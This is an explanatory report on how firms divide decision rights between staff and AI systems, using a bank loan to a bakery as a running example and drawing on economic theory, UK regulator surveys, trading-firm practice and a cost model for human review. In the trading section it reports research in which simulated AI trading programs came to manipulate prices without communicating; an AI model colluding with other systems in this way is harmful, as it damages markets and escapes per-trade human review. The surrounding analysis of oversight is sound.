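# How enterprises allocate decision rights between staff and AI systems

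## What is a decision right, and how can an AI system hold one?

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a kind of decision on a firm's behalf, such as hiring a clerk, setting a price, paying a claim or refusing a loan. Companies have long divided these rights among owners, managers and staff through job descriptions, budgets and spending limits. A company that uses artificial intelligence must also settle which decisions a system may make alone, which it may only propose, and which stay with people. Economists developed much of the vocabulary for this in the 1980s and 1990s with human subordinates in mind, and much of it also fits software.

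Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 to replace an oven. An AI system reads the accounts, estimates the chance of default and recommends a refusal. A loan officer looks at the recommendation, agrees and sends the letter. On paper the officer made the decision, because the bank's rules let the officer approve or refuse loans of this size. The officer may feel that the system made it, because the officer hasn't gone against a recommendation in months. One could also argue that the head of credit decided, by setting the highest acceptable chance of default a year before the bakery applied, or that the agency that sold the scores did, if the bank buys them from outside.

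### Four steps in one decision

All of these answers can be right, because different parties can hold different parts of a decision. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation is coming up with proposals, ratification is choosing which ones go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, because the same people usually do both, and group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

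In the bakery's case, the AI system initiates the decision by proposing a refusal, and the officer ratifies it. Whoever sends the letter implements the decision, and a risk team monitors it by later comparing predicted with actual defaults. The bank could instead let the system ratify loans under £5,000 and leave larger ones to the officer. It could also have the officer propose loans and software block any that break lending policy, in which case the officer would manage the decision and the system would control it.

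Fama and Jensen argue that an organisation puts its owners at risk when it lets people who decide with other people's money both manage and control the same decision, because those people do not bear most of the gains and losses. They argue that large companies, professional partnerships and non-profits survive partly because they keep management and control apart. A small firm can do without the separation, since the person deciding usually owns the business and bears the losses from mistakes. An AI system owns nothing, so ownership cannot replace the separation in its case. A bank whose system scores, approves and pays out has to assign the monitoring elsewhere.

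The fit is imperfect because Fama and Jensen worried about self-interest, which a credit model does not have. But software can still depart from its owner's interests. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that someone has to define the firm's aims and put them into digital form, which is hard to do correctly.

### Where the knowledge is

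Suppose the bakery's takings fell because roadworks closed its street for eight months. The officer, who walks past every day, knows this, but the system has only the takings. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, call knowledge like the officer's specific, because it is hard to pass on. General knowledge, such as prices and quantities, is easy to pass on. A firm decides better when whoever has the authority to decide also has the relevant knowledge, so it can either pass the knowledge to whoever holds the decision right or give the right to whoever has the knowledge.

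The roadworks would fit on one line of a form, but someone would have to know beforehand that they were going to matter. Without that foresight, the bank must gather many local facts, most of which it will never use. Jensen and Meckling count the cost of gathering them all as the true cost of transferring the knowledge.

Leaving the decision with the officer can also lead to losses, because the officer may earn a bonus based on the number of loans or be a friend of the baker. Economists call the losses from such conflicts of interest, plus the expense of guarding against them, agency costs. Jensen and Meckling plot how the cost of poor information falls and the cost of conflicting aims rises as a decision right moves down from the chief executive's office. The best place for the right is the level at which moving it one more step down would add as much in agency costs as it saved in information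 costs. Even there, poor information and conflicting aims lead the firm to make some bad decisions.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI shifts this balance towards headquarters, because it makes local knowledge easier to record and copy and lets headquarters process far more of it. The paper models a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. When only a manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better if that manager also controls the assets that go with it. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the better arrangement depends on how much headquarters adds by coordinating the two sites. Central control is certain to be better if coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment by more than one plus three times the share of that return the manager could achieve alone. If that share is one half, a multiplier above 2.5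 guarantees that central control is better, though it can also be better at lower multipliers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and they read the early evidence as largely consistent with this. But their argument is about AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and it concerns who owns assets as much as who approves decisions. Jensen and Meckling thought information technology could move decisions either to headquarters or to local managers, and they gave an example of each. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to direct its stores from headquarters, at times hour by hour. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who could then do much of the buying themselves. For the bank, much depends on whether the roadworks are ever recorded in the file.

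### Formal and real authority

A bank can leave the right to decide with the officer and still lose the officer's judgement. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects whose value neither knows at first. Each spends effort on finding out, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate has proposed. An uninformed superior does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to guess, provided that their aims are not too far apart.

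The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the loan officer studies one file in ten closely enough to form an independent view, and the system has a usable recommendation on every file, the system has real authority over nine loans in ten, even though the officer's name is on all of them.

An officer who accepts every recommendation without learning enough to disagree keeps only formal authority. This can happen even to a diligent officer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors rubber-stamp more when they have too many subordinates to supervise and when decisions are urgent. A long queue of AI recommendations can create both conditions.

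The record of acceptances does not settle the matter, because an officer who studied each file and agreed would leave the same record. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that a subordinate may hold back a proposal he expects them to reject. A model trained on past approvals might show a similar bias and propose mostly what officers already accept.

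The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on a loan of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts that the applicant had failed to get a loan from a German bank, which had relied on a score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. The bank had formally made the decision, but the German court that referred the case said that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this factual finding made the score itself a decision. EU data protection law restricts automated decisions about individuals, and Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes that the duty to comply now applies to the scoring agency as well as the lender, where the lender relies strongly on the score.

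Aghion and Tirole also found that losing control has a benefit, because a subordinate whom nobody overrules has more reason to look for good projects. Software does not try harder when its superior stops checking, so that benefit disappears when the subordinate is software. Athey and colleagues rebuilt the model with an AI system working beside an employee, whose effort may then fall. The more often the AI finds the answer, the less the employee gains by looking, and the employee may "fall asleep at the wheel". The effect is stronger when the AI has the final say.

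Athey and colleagues' simplest cost function illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an employee shares the firm's aims exactly and, working alone, always finds the best option. If the firm adds an AI system that finds it half the time, the employee's effort halves, and between them they find the best option 75% of the time, down from 100% without the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sensibly choose a less reliable system, or leave the final decision with staff, to keep people attentive. This result is theoretical and depends on how sharply effort responds; where staff barely slacken, a more reliable AI improves the firm's decisions. Direct evidence is limited. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on technology and workplace design and found only 14 that bear directly on who holds decision authority.

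### Liability stays with the firm

Jensen and Meckling describe a firm's control system as one that measures performance and then rewards or punishes it. Only the measuring applies to an AI system, because nobody can sue it, dismiss it or pay it a bonus. A bank can retrain a credit model, narrow its permissions or switch it off, but the prospect of being switched off will not make the model more careful in assessing borrowers.

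The law starts from the same premise. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement assumes that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone else. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that a business cannot escape liability by pointing out that a chatbot produced a false statement. It adds that the taskforce's statement is not law, but that English judges have adopted earlier ones from the same body. Aghion and Tirole similarly cite the legal view that a superior should answer for harm a subordinate causes when the superior had the power to intervene and the subordinate has little money to pay damages, and an AI system has no money at all.

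An AI system holds a decision right only as long as the firm agrees to treat the system's output as the firm's own decision. Employees hold their rights on somewhat similar terms. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a machine operator may run the machine but may not sell it and keep the proceeds. Unlike an AI system, however, the operator has a job and a reputation to lose.

In British finance, the Senior Managers Regime also makes named senior executives answerable for the parts of the business they run. Mills (2026) studied AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. *The Mills Review* reports that no firm argued for changing this model of accountability, although many are considering how to keep complying as they automate.

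### Approving beforehand or stepping in afterwards

Firms mostly describe their arrangements in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended or did. It is possible under both arrangements, but it is easier before the AI's output takes effect. The officer who disagrees with a draft refusal can simply not send it, whereas changing course is expensive once the bank has paid out £40,000 and the baker has bought the oven.

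Aghion and Tirole analysed supervision after the fact, which they called contingent delegation. The subordinate needs no prior approval, but the superior can evaluate the result and stop it, at a cost. If that cost lies between the smaller and larger amounts that might be at stake, the superior will reverse only the decisions with the larger amount at stake. She will let the rest stand, including some she would have refused beforehand. A firm that moves its staff from in the loop to on the loop therefore accepts, explicitly or not, some small errors.

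The distinction matters more with AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and can act through other software. An agent handling the bakery's application might request missing accounts, query a company register, draft the contract and schedule the payment. Mills warns that people use "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old rule-based workflows. Mills reserves the word for systems that choose their own method and tools and judge when they need a person's input.

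Banks and many other large firms organise oversight in three lines. In lending, the first line is the staff who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is risk staff, who challenge the first line, for instance by questioning the credit model or the cut-off. The third is internal auditors, who check both groups. The loan officer who reviews the system's recommendation belongs to the first line, so that review is not the independent challenge that the other two lines provide.

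### Five roles for the person

Many arrangements are possible between a tool that summarises accounts and a system that lends money unattended. Mills adapts a scheme by Feng and colleagues (2025) to sort them into five types, each named after the role left to the human. Most of the Review's examples involve a consumer choosing savings or switching products, but the roles also fit the bank's side of the bakery loan.

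| Person's role | What the AI system does | What the loan officer does | Steps the system holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises the bakery's accounts on request | Assesses the case and decides | None |
| Collaborator | Works through loan sizes and repayment terms with the officer | Revises the plan alongside the system and decides | Part of initiation |
| Consultant | Compares the options and recommends a refusal | Adds what the file lacks, such as the roadworks, and decides | Initiation |
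| Approver | Prepares the decision, the letter and any payment | Authorises them before they go out | Initiation and implementation |
| Observer | Approves or refuses, and pays out, within limits the bank has set | Watches results and steps in if something looks wrong | Initiation, ratification and implementation |

The consultant's role is less clear than the table suggests. In the Review's summary, the AI compares and recommends while the human decides. Later, the Review describes the AI as leading and the human as giving guidance, and its example is a system that builds a plan for switching products and asks the customer for preferences. In the bakery case, the officer could grant the loan under the first description, but under the second would mention the roadworks and the system would carry on. A firm that uses the label in its own rules would have to say which arrangement it means.

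Mills does not predict that every use of AI will move through the whole spectrum, and reports that retail finance firms still mostly keep humans in the loop. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* nonetheless argues that the spectrum pushes the Review's reliance on existing regulation to its limit.

The system gains formal authority over the single loan only in the last row, but it can gain real authority much earlier. Mills notes that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the output. An approver in that position has little more control than an observer. Firms record formal authority in an approval matrix, a table stating who may approve each kind of decision and up to what limit, but the matrix cannot show whether the officer read the file.

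At the observer stage, the officer no longer signs off on individual loan decisions. People still choose, but they do so earlier and for many loans at once, when they set the limits within which the system may act. If the system refuses the bakery's loan, the head of credit, who had never heard of the bakery, is the person who came closest to deciding.

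## How much authority have firms given to AI systems?

Most of the UK financial firms that regulators have questioned in detail now run AI agents, but hardly any report letting them act freely. The evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth AI survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. In that group, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

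The 105 firms described four levels of freedom for their agents. Most firms (80%) used agents for decision support, which leaves the decision with a person. In 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules. In 22%, agents had conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement as they act.

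These shares add up to 150% because one firm can run several agents with different permissions. The bakery's bank might have one agent that summarises accounts for loan officers, another that resets customers' passwords under fixed rules, and a third that drafts loan contracts but must ask before sending them. That bank would count at three of the four levels. Each percentage is the share of firms with at least one agent at that level, so readers can infer little from it about the typical agent. A bank with 200 decision-support agents and one password agent adds as much to the 46% as a bank that runs its whole back office on rule-following agents.

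### Freedom and authority

The four levels rank agents by how freely they work, not by how much they decide. An agent that acts within predefined rules has little freedom, but if the rules require it to approve every loan under £5,000 to a borrower whose chance of default is below 3%, it approves those loans without an officer reviewing them. An agent with conditional autonomy may choose its own method and tools but still need permission before any money leaves the bank. The rule-following agent then has more formal authority over lending, even though it ranks lower on the regulators' scale.

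The 46% may therefore matter more than the 2% to the question of who decides. Its importance depends on what the rules cover, since resetting a password and granting a loan both count as actions within predefined rules.

Firms' answers about particular uses suggest that most of the rules cover minor matters. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of 105 firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. About 16% used agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned uses. The most common agents help staff with office work and writing code.

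All these figures leave out AI that is not an agent, such as a conventional credit model, which makes one calculation and uses no other software. A bank could truthfully report that no agent approves customer outcomes while a credit model approves thousands of applicants a week.

### Comparison with 2024

The regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered all types of AI. In it, 118 firms reported on their use cases, which are particular applications such as fraud detection. About 55% of the use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Read literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2%. One chart's caption refers to firms,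 but the surrounding text refers to use cases.

The 2% from 2024 is a share of use cases and the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching figures do not show that nothing has changed. If 2% of use cases are fully autonomous, far more than 2% of firms can have one. The median firm in 2024 had nine use cases. If the autonomous ones are spread randomly across firms, a firm with nine use cases has a 17% probability of having at least one that is fully autonomous (1 − 0.98⁹). For a large UK bank with the median of 39 use cases, the probability is about 55%.

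Firms are unlikely to have withdrawn as much authority from AI in two years as that reading implies, because adoption was rising. More likely, the 2% in 2026 refers to agents alone, while the 2% in 2024 could include systems such as a fraud filter that has blocked card payments unaided for years. The share of firms using AI at all, the simplest measure, was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators warn against comparing even these figures directly because the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

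Another drawback of counting use cases is that each one gets the same weight. A system that blocks thousands of payments a day counts the same as a tool that sorts the post. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality (how much harm or loss could follow if a system goes wrong) and 16% as high. A firm can therefore fully automate most of its use cases and still keep people in charge of all those that could ruin it.

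### Surveys that found more autonomy

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive, a trade news site. That would be 58% of all the firms, which looks irreconcilable with the 2% in the UK survey.

Much of this gap could come from how "autonomy" is defined. If the word covers every agent that can act at all, it includes the three UK levels above decision support. The share of UK firms with such agents would then be between 46%, if every firm with conditionally or broadly autonomous agents also had agents that follow rules, and 70%, if no firm had agents at more than one of the three levels. If these are shares of all 105 firms, they correspond to 58% to 88% of the firms that had agents (80% of the total). The looser definition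 could therefore raise the UK figure from about 2% to as much as 88%. Getting to 93% would require also counting some decision support as autonomy, or assuming that the Alliance reached bolder firms.

A third survey falls between these extremes, but it measures something else. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and its partners, surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% still at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. The Centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production.

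The Centre, much like Mills, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that choose their own steps and tools. By this definition, every firm with an agent has given it some autonomy, so a figure like the Alliance's 93% is not surprising. But the Centre's 52% measures how far firms have adopted the technology, which doesn't show what they allow agents to do. For example, a firm may use hundreds of agents and require each one to ask for approval before every payment.

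The samples differ as well. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recruited firms through partner networks, direct outreach and LinkedIn, and warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Of its 352 firms, 203 were fintechs (newer financial companies built around technology). Among the fintechs, 57% were piloting or using agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. More than a third of all the firms had 50 or fewer employees, and 58% came from emerging and developing economies.

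The Cambridge sample shows less use of agents than the UK survey, although it is tilted towards enthusiasts and fintechs and so ought to show more. This is probably partly because the UK survey is more recent. The UK category of decision support may also contribute, since it can include assistants too simple to meet the Cambridge definition.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
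|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | AI use cases with fully autonomous decision-making | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | 105 UK financial firms | Firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2026 | 105 UK financial firms | Firms with at least one agent acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | Firms piloting or using agentic AI | 52% |
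| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, as reported by CIO Dive | Financial firms with agents | Firms that give their agents autonomy | 93% |

The UK survey is the most useful of these for a firm that wants to know how its peers divide decisions between staff and AI, because its levels at least distinguish AI that acts from AI that advises. But its sample is so small that three more firms reporting broadly autonomous agents would have raised their share from 2% to 5%.

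### Agents outside finance

Evidence from other industries is thinner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and carried out 20 detailed case studies, across 26 fields. It found that 68% of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers mostly chose simple designs they could control, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge whether the agent had done well.

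An agent can make a consequential decision in fewer than ten steps. With the bakery's application, it could go from missing accounts to scheduled payment in four, and the last step would commit the bank to £40,000. Another agent might take a hundred steps through old filings without deciding anything. A step count measures how long people leave an agent alone, but measuring its authority would require knowing which steps it can take without asking. The ten-step figure is also a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

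Governments also survey firms about AI, though often for other purposes. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) combines a survey with in-depth interviews. It covers how many businesses use AI, how often, in which departments and at what cost, and includes a section on how they make decisions about deployment. Deciding to deploy a system is separate from deciding what it may then decide. For example, a retailer's board might choose an AI customer service agent but leave a junior manager to set the largest refund the agent can grant.

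### Who decides trades

Trading is a good test of the surveys because each trade is a distinct decision and a bad one loses money immediately. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026, says that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will protect their jobs for a while.

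Executives at some of the same firms described their practice in similar terms at a conference in New York, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which draws on Business Insider reporting from October 2026. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but does not want them to have AI form an investment thesis independently. Andrew Janian, Citadel's interim chief technology officer, said that strict controls keep its agents inside designated environments.

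These accounts are consistent with the UK survey, where at most 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades. But they are firms' descriptions of themselves, reported second-hand, and "deciding a trade" is open to interpretation. Suppose a fund manager decides to sell a million shares, and software chooses when to sell each batch and at what price. The fund could honestly call this a human decision because the manager made the most important choice, even though the software made hundreds of smaller ones.

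AI can also influence a trade before anyone places it. According to Hedgeweek, some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. In Fama and Jensen's terms, such a system helps initiate the decision, even though a person ratifies it. Greg Bond, chief investment officer at the fund manager Man Group, warned at the conference of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to rely too heavily on AI output. A portfolio manager who did so would still have the formal authority to trade but would lose much of the real authority.

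AI trading also carries risks that no single firm can address by checking its own trades. The 凤凰网 article describes research at the Wharton School, a US business school, that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to one another's moves. A person who approved each trade separately might see nothing wrong.

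### The limits of self-reported data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from firms describing their own arrangements. These descriptions can be accurate about formal authority, because a manager can look up whether an agent needs approval before it pays a supplier. They are much less reliable about real authority, because a firm whose staff study every approval request gives the regulators the same answer as a firm whose staff click "approve" on all of them.

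The gap between formal and actual authority may be widest in software development. This is the most mature use of AI in the Cambridge survey, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. A bank may still require an engineer to approve each change, and report that it does, even though its engineers can no longer read all the code they approve.

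Firms also have reasons to slant their answers, and the direction probably depends on who asks. A bank answering its supervisor would like to appear in control of its agents, while a fintech answering a survey it found on LinkedIn may prefer to appear advanced. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance raises a related worry about its results on profit, because respondents were often likely to be the people championing AI in their firms. These incentives would push the UK figures on autonomy down and those from voluntary industry surveys up, which is the pattern in the table. Nobody has measured how large the effect is.

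Even firms that answer surveys candidly may not know how much authority their AI systems have. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought some of it from other companies. By 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. If a supplier's update lets a claims system settle cases it used to refer to staff, the insurer's survey answers could become out of date without anyone there noticing. Ongoing monitoring would help, but only about half of firms in the full UK survey reported it, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

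Asking firms who is accountable for AI is a poor way to find out who has authority. In 2024, 72% of firms that used or planned to use AI held executive leadership accountable for it, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who use it. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. An executive who is accountable for a lending system may never have approved a loan, and these answers do not identify who could have stopped a loan.

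Opinions differ even on who should be held responsible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of firms. The firms' most common preference, at 35%, was to assign responsibility case by case.

To measure AI systems' authority directly, firms would report by type of decision rather than by system. For each type, such as small business loans or refunds, they would give the number of decisions that took effect without a person's approval, the amount of money those decisions involved, and how often staff departed from the AI's recommendation. Such firm-level figures are scarce, and the few academic papers on decision authority that Espinal Maya found do little to make up for the shortage.

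Some firms already keep part of the record needed to measure the formal authority of their AI systems. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports from an October conference that the hedge fund Two Sigma automatically tracks who owns each of its agents and which tools the agent can use. Such a list shows what each agent is able to do, but outsiders seldom see one. Robinson has begun a database of how financial firms use AI, with 79 entries from more than 40 companies, but has had to compile it from interviews, conference talks and technical posts, where the firms choose what to disclose.

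## How do firms decide which decisions to automate?

Telstra, a large Australian telecommunications company, has twice let outside researchers describe how it decides whether to approve an AI system. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026), a proposal starts with an online form, then receives an impact rating, and goes to a committee if the rating is high.

Suppose a Telstra team wants an AI system to decide which customers with overdue bills get more time to pay. The team starts on a single platform, which guides it through every later step and enters the system in a register open to all staff. The team has to explain the system's expected value, cost and risks, and whether AI is the right tool. It then answers yes/no questions, which are in plain English because more and more of the people proposing AI systems are not technical staff. The answers determine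 whether the system is classified as high or low impact.

A system that affects whether people keep their phone service would presumably count as high impact, so it would go to the AI Risk Oversight Council. The council meets weekly and includes staff from legal, data, risk, human resources and customer design. The team can bring the council an early idea for informal advice, then return for formal endorsement once the project is ready. Privacy and cyber security specialists assess the system separately, and the council only confirms that they have done so.

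Telstra's *Building Trust in the Age of AI* adds that every system has a named owner and that the company considers and documents whether a person must directly oversee the AI's decisions. In the example, the team would use this documentation to record whether the system grants extra time itself or only recommends it. The council rules on that arrangement once, and the system may then handle thousands of customers under it.

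According to the Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), the council's slower predecessor met fortnightly and could approve a use, recommend ways to reduce its risks, or escalate it to a council of executives. Telstra redesigned the process after staff raised concerns about its speed, consistency and overlap with other teams. The company also dropped a "medium impact" category because it caused confusion.

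With only two categories, much depends on where the line between them falls, and the people answering the questions usually want the project to go ahead. Telstra's AI risk team checks the low-impact entries monthly, so a wrongly rated system could run for weeks before anyone corrects the rating. Neither case study reports how many proposals the council has refused, which would help show how much difference the review makes.

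Mastercard screens proposals in a similar way. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), a survey with company case studies, describes how a central team at the company concentrates on uses that involve personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. Anything potentially high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders. Only 39% of the organisations surveyed, and only 52% of those using AI for automated decision-making, had an AI governance committee.

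### The usual criteria

The reviewers at the bakery's bank would probably begin with materiality. A wrong answer about branch opening hours costs little, while a bad £40,000 loan could cost most of that sum. But small errors add up when a system repeats them. A refund system that overpays each claim by £5 loses £5 million over a million claims. High volume makes automation attractive because it spreads the cost of building the system over more decisions, but it also means that a flaw in the system affects more of them.

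A firm can rely on catching mistakes afterwards only if it can reverse them. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the Mills Review expects an AI system's autonomy to depend on the risk of the activity, how reversible the decision is and the strength of the firm's governance. Firms could automate more of the routine tasks that are easy to undo, and keep more human control over valuable or consequential ones. Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm to the customer. A bank can reopen a refused loan application in minutes, but a baker who needed the loan for an oven may already have lost a month's trade.

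Firms also consider the effect on customers and staff, which may not match the amount of money at stake. A shift rota, for example, involves no direct spending but can leave an employee without childcare. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a test that assesses such effects separately from savings. To be automated, a role must first offer a positive net benefit and then pass four risk tests, which include loss of tacit knowledge, regulatory exposure and customers' trust. If a role fails the knowledge test, a person keeps the job. If it fails the regulatory test, AI can do the work under supervision, and if it fails the trust test, a person makes the decision with help from AI.

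How easy an output is to check gets less attention, although it may decide whether automation saves anything. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork, each in three set-ups. In the simplest, the AI did the task without indicating which answers were doubtful, so a person had to check all of them. In the second, the AI also cited its sources and stated its confidence in each answer, and people needed to check only 49% of the output. The target was to let through errors in no more than 1% of items, and 17 of 20 tested combinations met it. In the third, the AI also checked its own work, which cut the share people needed to check to 44% but took nearly twice as long as the second set-up and met the target in 16 of 20 combinations.

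Ahuja argues that a tool is worthwhile even with full review if checking its work takes much less time than doing it, as when the tool copies a fee from a contract. The tool saves little when checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching it, as in work that needs judgement. The study is small, its pass marks reflect one practitioner's view, and most of its documents were cleaner than real ones. Still, the bank could usefully ask how long an officer would need to spot a wrong recommendation in the bakery's file.

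### When review pays

A firm can combine most of these criteria in a simple calculation. Human review is worthwhile when the losses it prevents, minus the losses it causes, exceed its cost. The losses it prevents are the AI's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch times the loss per error. The losses it causes come from reviewers overturning correct outputs.

Suppose the bank's system is wrong on 2% of applications, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, each uncaught error costs £400 and each review costs £3. Review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × £400 = £4.80 of losses per application, so the bank gains £1.80 after paying for the review. Now suppose reviewers also reverse 1% of the correct outputs, at a cost of £200 each. These reversals cost 0.98 × 0.01 × £200 = £1.96 per application, so the bank loses 16p overall.

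The bank would now do better to drop the review or review more selectively. If the system's uncertainty predicts its errors, its error rate might be 5% on the quarter of applications where it is least certain and 1% on the rest, which still averages 2%.

| Per application reviewed | All, no wrong reversals | All, with wrong reversals | Least certain quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
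| Losses prevented | £4.80 | £4.80 | £12.00 | £2.40 |
| Losses from wrong reversals | £0 | £1.96 | £1.90 | £1.98 |
| Cost of review | £3.00 | £3.00 | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| Net gain | £1.80 | −£0.16 | £7.10 | −£2.58 |

On 1,000 applications, reviewing everything loses £160, while reviewing the doubtful 250 gains £1,775. Whether to review every case also depends on what mistakes cost. With wrong reversals included, doing so saves money once the error rate passes about 2.1%. If errors cost £40 and wrong reversals £20, the error rate would have to pass 13%. A similar rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also implies that one confidence threshold will not suit every field on a form, because errors in some fields cost more and reviewers are better at spotting some errors than others.

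Firms can easily forget to count the correct decisions that a reviewer will wrongly reverse, because they tend to think review can only help. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that sending a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often on those cases than the system is. In its case study, on environmental data, the break-even accuracy was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse. It takes experiments and field studies to find out how often real reviewers catch errors, and a firm that simply assumes 60% may be badly wrong.

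### What the calculation leaves out

The £3 is an average, and reviewers' time is more valuable when they are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for delay, since each extra minute on one file keeps every later file waiting. In its model, reviewers skip the cases that look safe and spend longer on the riskier ones, and how risky a case must be to justify a check depends on how harmful the delay is. A bank could therefore speed up its first drafts and still answer customers more slowly if the same three officers have to review them all.

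Rare disasters can reverse the result. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs the bank £2 million instead of £400. The average loss per error rises from £400 to about £600, and reviewing every application goes from losing 16p per application to gaining £2.24. But the bank would struggle to learn this from its records. Over 100,000 applications it would see about 2,000 errors, with an 82% chance that none of them cost £2 million. The bank would also have to assume that reviewers catch such errors as often as ordinary ones, although they have never seen one.

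The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. If the bank wrongly refuses the bakery, it loses some interest, but the baker may lose the business. A bank that follows the rule strictly will therefore review risky approvals much more carefully than harsh refusals. Because the calculation uses an average error rate, it also doesn't show which applicants bear the errors. A 2% error rate could mean 1% for nine-tenths of applicants and 11% for the rest, perhaps people with short credit histories.

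Finally, once the bank stops reviewing a group of applications, it no longer knows whether the group's error rate is still 1%. Under the rule, checking a small random sample would be a net cost, but without one the bank would be relying on old data.

### Effort changes with authority

The 60% catch rate depends partly on how hard staff look, and in the model by Athey and colleagues, they look less hard when the AI has the final say. But if staff have the final say, an employee who investigates may choose the option they prefer over the one that is best for the firm.

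Suppose the AI finds the firm's best option half the time, and that option is worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own favourite. Under the model's simplest cost of effort, the employee learns enough to choose 75% of the time when in charge, but only 50% of the time when the AI is. Who should be in charge then depends on how closely the employee's aims match the firm's:

- If the employee's favourite is worth 90% as much to the firm as the best option, the firm gets 80% of the highest possible value with the employee in charge and 72.5% with the AI in charge.
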